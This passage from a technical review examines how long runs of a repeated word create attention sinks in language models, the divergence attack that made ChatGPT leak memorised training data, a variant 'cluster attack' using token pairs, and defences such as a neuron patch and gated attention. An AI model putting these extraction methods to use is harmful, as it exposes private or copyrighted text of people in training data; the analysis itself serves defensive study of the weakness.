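If every copy has a short value vector, like those Fu and colleagues measured, a head that looks back at the run for the word to repeat may also retrieve very little. Nobody has tested whether this makes the model stop repeating.

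Peng and colleagues have some evidence that extra first-like tokens damage predictions. They repeated the opening token of ordinary texts up to eight times and measured the loss (prediction error) on the text that followed. In Llama 3.2 1B, loss rose from 3.22 to 3.92 when the repeated token was BoS and from 3.32 to 3.66 when it was the first word token. Only copies of the same token come before each copy, so the model represents them all identically in every layer, however short the run. The test doesn't separate the effect of extra sinks from that of an unusual opening, and a higher loss is a much milder failure than divergence.

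### The role of position encoding

Yona and colleagues write that rotary encoding makes it harder for a model to distinguish the first token from repeated ones. This is compatible with Kiya and colleagues' finding that random position codes hardly changed the sink in most models, because rotary encoding doesn't create the first token's sink. With rotary encoding, the model has to infer which token is first from how mixed each token's attention output is, and that inference fails on a run of copies. BLOOM's copies also became indistinguishable under a different encoding that leaves the value vectors unchanged, while GPT-2, which adds position to the hidden state, kept its sink.

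Kiya and colleagues changed only the first token's key, not its query, so they can't exclude every effect of rotary encoding. But their result makes it unlikely that a sink depends on the first key having its usual rotation.

Yona and colleagues found that different tokens can also create sinks if the same first-layer head handles them, so a filter that blocks repeated words doesn't fix the cause.

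## The patch, and how much of the training-data leak is explained

If a few neurons turn repeated tokens into attention sinks, holding those neurons' activations at an ordinary level should prevent the sinks from forming. Yona and colleagues propose a patch that does this in a few lines of code, without retraining the model.

### How the patch works

A model first reads the whole prompt at once, a phase engineers call prefill. It then generates its answer one token at a time, which they call decoding. If we count positions from zero, BoS is at position 0 and the first token of the user's text is at position 1. In LLaMA-2, the patch acts on neuron 7890 in layer 1:

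1. During prefill, it stores the neuron's value at position 1.
2. It writes that value to every later position and leaves position 0 alone.
3. During decoding, it writes the same value to each new token.

Unlike the ablation, this leaves BoS with its sink, and the neuron should no longer create one anywhere else.

The stored value is only one of the two readings that the neuron multiplies, the one that doesn't pass through SiLU. For every position $i$ from 1 onwards, the patched activation is

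$$\text{SiLU}(g \cdot x_i)\,(u \cdot x_1)$$

where $x_i$ is the state at position $i$ and $x_1$ is the state of the second token. A repeated token can still produce a large first reading, but the patch removes the second factor from what is normally close to a square. Suppose both readings are 30 for a repeated token and the stored value is 1 (these numbers are made up). The activation then falls from 900 to 30.

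The patch works only if the second token is not an attention sink. If a text has no BoS token and starts with a repeated word, the second token has exactly the same state as the first, so the patch would store a sink's value and copy it to the rest of the text.

Yona and colleagues' "cluster attack", which uses different tokens that share a first-layer head, raises a similar problem. For the pair "Sch" and "Com", the norms after layer 1 were 18.4 and 16.5, far above those of other tokens except BoS. If this pair opens a prompt, one of the two tokens is at position 1 whether or not BoS comes first. In a chat system, the developer's template usually fills the opening positions, which would make this harder to exploit. Yona and colleagues say the patch also mitigates the cluster attack, but they give no measurements of this and didn't quantify how often the attack succeeds without the patch.

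The code also edits only neuron 7890, one of the two sink neurons identified in LLaMA-2, so neuron 10411 can still respond to repeats. A workshop poster by Yona and colleagues shows the same one-neuron version. Neuron 7890 may contribute most of the effect, since it contains the model's "super weight", but the paper doesn't separate the two neurons' contributions.

### The effect on other tasks

The patch also affects ordinary text, where full stops and line breaks can develop massive activations, because it suppresses this neuron's contribution to them. To check whether this harms performance, Yona and colleagues ran three models on five standard tests, covering exam questions (MMLU), likely endings of passages (HellaSwag), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), ambiguous references (WinoGrande) and school science (AI2-ARC). The table gives each original score and the change in points after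 patching.

| Test | LLaMA-1 7B | Change | LLaMA-2 7B | Change | Mistral 7B Instruct | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 29.81 | +0.12 | 41.20 | +0.97 | 53.41 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag | 56.97 | −0.02 | 57.12 | +0.01 | 56.23 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | 31.21 | −1.83 | 34.15 | +0.24 | 53.37 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 69.93 | 0.00 | 68.98 | +0.08 | 69.30 | −0.48 |
| AI2-ARC | 41.89 | +0.26 | 43.52 | −0.18 | 50.17 | −0.51 |

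Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible. That is fair for LLaMA-2, whose average score rose by 0.2 points, but less so for Mistral, whose scores fell on all five tests, by an average of 0.7 points. If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all five scores would fall one time in 32. The loss is still small, and without error bars it is hard to tell how much of it is noise.

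Llama 3 8B is missing from the table, although Yona and colleagues identified its sink neurons. The tests are also multiple-choice questions on fairly short texts, so they reveal little about long answers or about documents that legitimately contain long runs of one token, such as tables and code.

### Whether the patched model keeps repeating

The evidence that the patch stops divergence is a few sample outputs. Yona and colleagues show LLaMA-1's responses to two prompts, one repeating "poem" and the other "company", with and without the patch. Neither response to "poem" repeats the word faithfully. One moves through "poems", "poetry" and "rhymes" until it gets stuck on "rhyming". The other turns into an essay about the United States in the 19th century that repeats the same few sentences. On this prompt, the patch changed how the model diverged but did not stop it from diverging. One of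 the outputs for "company" ends in advertising copy about "a leading provider" of business solutions.

Two prompts are too few to establish a success rate. A better test would compare the patched and unpatched models on hundreds of prompts, like the 500 that Ko and colleagues used or the 3,750 in the *Gemini 2.5* report. It would also need to measure how long each model kept repeating, because a model that switches from "poem" to "rhyming" has failed the task even if it never reveals anything private.

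In theory, a patched model should still drift somewhat. The convergence theorem doesn't depend on the sink neurons, so the instruction's influence still fades over a long run of repeats. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that their patch doesn't fully remove the weakness of causally masked transformers to repeated tokens.

### Do sinks cause the divergence?

Attention sinks explain the data leak only if three claims hold: long repeats create sinks, sinks make the model diverge, and divergence releases memorised text. The theorem, the measured norms and the ablation strongly support the first claim, provided that "sink" means a token with the internal state of a first token, not one that receives a first token's share of attention.

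The claim that sinks cause divergence is plausible but much less well supported. The ablation measured norms and not the model's output, and there are too few sample outputs to make up for that. Yona and colleagues found that repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" created no sinks in LLaMA-2. If sinks cause divergence, the model should repeat those words for longer than it repeats "the". They report the norms for these words but not how long the model kept repeating them.

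If sinks cause divergence, both should begin after about the same number of repeats in the same model. In the four models that Yona and colleagues measured, sinks took between 450 and 4,000 repeats to appear. When Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT a prompt that already contained the repeated token, it often diverged after fewer than 200. These numbers don't conflict, because they come from different models, and Yona and colleagues don't report both numbers for any one model.

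Repetition can also disrupt a model at much lower counts than these. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) placed up to 30 copies of a word before a gap and measured the probability that the model would fill the gap with that word. When the gap came directly after the run, the probability rose and levelled off at about 20 copies in the three models tested. When a new clause such as "The word I keep thinking about is" came in between, the probability rose at first and then fell. In Qwen2.5-14B, it averaged 22.3% after three copies and 6.5% after 30.

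All 13 models showed this later fall. For each word, Wang measured the drop from its peak to its value at 30 copies, and the average drop ranged from 14% to 73% of the peak. The pattern also appeared in Spanish, Chinese, German and French. Instruction tuning increased the drop in Qwen2.5-7B from 46% to 55%.

The attention measurements resemble part of the sink account. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of the gap's attention that went to the whole run rose from about 11% at three copies to 47% at 30, while the share per copy fell from about 4% to 1.6%. A run can therefore take attention away from the rest of the text even though each copy receives little.

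Wang doesn't claim that this is the mechanism Yona and colleagues describe, and there are good reasons not to assume it is. Thirty copies are far fewer than the 450 or more that sinks required. Two of the 13 models were versions of ModernBERT, which reads text in both directions and so has no causal mask to isolate the first token, yet both showed the fall. The task is also different. A model that is repeating a word has to predict it directly after the run, and Wang found that more copies helped there. The experiment shows that repeated words can become harder to retrieve without the full first-token circuit, so finding a sink during divergence doesn't prove that the sink caused it.

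### Why memorised text comes out

It is well established that divergence releases memorised text in ChatGPT, where repeating one word raised the rate of copied text about 150-fold. This effect has not been explained, and Yona and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

Yona and colleagues do give one example of possible leakage, from Pythia-12b, a model whose training data is public. After 50 repeats of "as", the model described how 3D printing begins with a digital model that software slices into layers. They found a web page in the training data that makes the same points, and describe the output as a rephrasing of it. The longest phrase the two passages share is "model is then sliced into", far short of the 50 matching tokens that Nasr and colleagues required. Many pages explain 3D printing this way, so a model could write the passage without having memorised any of them.

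Divergence alone isn't enough to release memorised text. LLaMA 7B diverged without producing any training data, even though LLaMA models had memorised some. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* notes that the research on ChatGPT also extracted training data from LLaMA, using other prompts.

One possible explanation for the leak is that repeating a word undoes the effect of chat training, so the model would reproduce memorised text as often as it would have without that training. Nasr and colleagues looked for a way to make ChatGPT "escape" its alignment training and return to ordinary text prediction, which is how a model behaves before developers teach it to hold a conversation. All the models they tested without such training produced some memorised text when they continued random snippets from the web. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, 0.85% of tokens belonged to copied passages, compared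 with 0.02% for the chat model.

The numbers fit only roughly. A 150-fold increase from 0.02% gives about 3%, which is several times the rate of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The two models may have memorised different amounts, or a repeated word may be better than a random snippet at making a model reproduce training data.

The content of the leaks suggests that the choice of repeated word affects what the model outputs. When the prompt contained "book" or "poem", Nasr and colleagues recovered paragraphs from novels and whole poems, including "The Raven". Repeating a sexually explicit word tended to produce explicit text. We would expect this if the model behaves as though the whole text were that one word, because it would then continue with the kind of document in which the word is common. This might also help explain why repeating "company" leaked far more training data than repeating "know",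 since company descriptions are often boilerplate that appears on many websites. Over 93% of the memorised strings appeared only once in the outputs, so a repeated word seems to lead to many different passages rather than one stored passage.

How much training data leaks also depends on how much a model has memorised. When Nasr and colleagues prompted Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B with random snippets, they detected over ten times more memorised text in one than in the other, although the two models are similar in size and accuracy. They also found that models trained for longer tended to memorise more. According to the *Gemini 2.5* report, Google's newer models memorise much less than their predecessors, which may be why so little of the newer models' text after divergence was copied from training data, even though they diverged often.

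Ko and colleagues looked for a signal that separates memorised text from other output after divergence. They found that memorised text tends to follow a sustained period of high entropy, in which the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. They consider this state necessary for making such leaks more likely, but don't claim that it is sufficient. It could link sinks to leakage if sinks raise entropy, but this has not yet been shown.

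### Removing sinks during training

Developers can also change the architecture so that a model never needs strong sinks. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate to each attention head. The gate multiplies the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which it computes from the current token's hidden state:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(X W_\theta)$$

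Here $Y$ is the head's output, $X$ is the hidden state, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. When a head has nothing useful to add, its gate values can be close to 0. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%. Performance also improved. In a model with 15 billion parameters, perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76 and the MMLU score rose by two points.

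Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show why a gate can replace a sink. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, a head's output is approximately

$$(1 - a_{\text{sink}}) \sum_{j \ne \text{sink}} \tilde{a}_j\, v_j$$

where $a_{\text{sink}}$ is the attention on the sink and the weights $\tilde{a}_j$ on the other tokens add up to one. A head that puts 90% of its attention on the sink therefore shrinks its output to about a tenth. The sink already works as a gate, and an explicit gate makes it unnecessary.

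The gate weakens some patterns of activity more than others. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) compared patterns across tokens before and after the gate in a gated model with one billion parameters. On a measure that adjusts for overall scale, patterns closely aligned with attention to sinks kept 74% of their strength, while weakly aligned ones kept 94.5%. The gap nearly disappeared when a single average value replaced the gate's separate value for each entry.

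*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* did not reproduce the published effect of gating in models of about one million parameters, so the benefit may depend on scale.

Sun and colleagues tested gates and several forms of normalisation in their 7-billion-parameter model. Perplexity stayed between 9.8 and 10.2 in all the versions below.

| Change to the model | Heads with a sink | Peak activation |
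|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra normalisation, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 |
| Entry-by-entry function in place of normalisation | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate for each channel, based on the hidden state | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate for each head, based on the hidden state | 6.4% | 186 |
| One gate per token, based on the hidden state | 31.2% | 316 |
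| Fixed gate for each head | 41.3% | 1,884 |

Changing the normalisation removed most of the massive activations but left the sinks. Gates removed both, but only when each head had its own gate and the gates responded to the current hidden state. The normalisation result limits how widely the patch can apply, because the patch works by preventing a neuron from producing massive activations. A model that forms sinks without them may have no such neuron to suppress.

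The learned constant in gpt-oss's softmax is a different design, known as a learned sink. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, tried a learned sink in a pilot model with 10 billion parameters. It absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but in others the first token remained the main sink. It didn't consistently improve perplexity, so they left it out of their final design. Fu and colleagues, by contrast, report no first-token sink in released models with learned sinks or gates, including gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next. The MiniMax pilot model used sparse attention, in which each token attends only to selected blocks of text, so it isn't a direct test of gpt-oss's design.

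Comparing gated and ungated models could separate two possible causes of divergence: attention sinks and the instruction's fading influence over a long run of repeated tokens. A gated model has almost no sinks, but its gate depends only on a token's own hidden state, so the instruction's influence should still fade. If a gated model kept repeating a word where an otherwise identical ungated model diverged, that would be strong evidence that sinks contribute to divergence. If both diverged at the same rate, the fading instruction would be the more likely cause. The experiments on gates and learned sinks described here don't settle the question, because they measured attention, activations and performance on ordinary tasks, not responses to repeated-word prompts.
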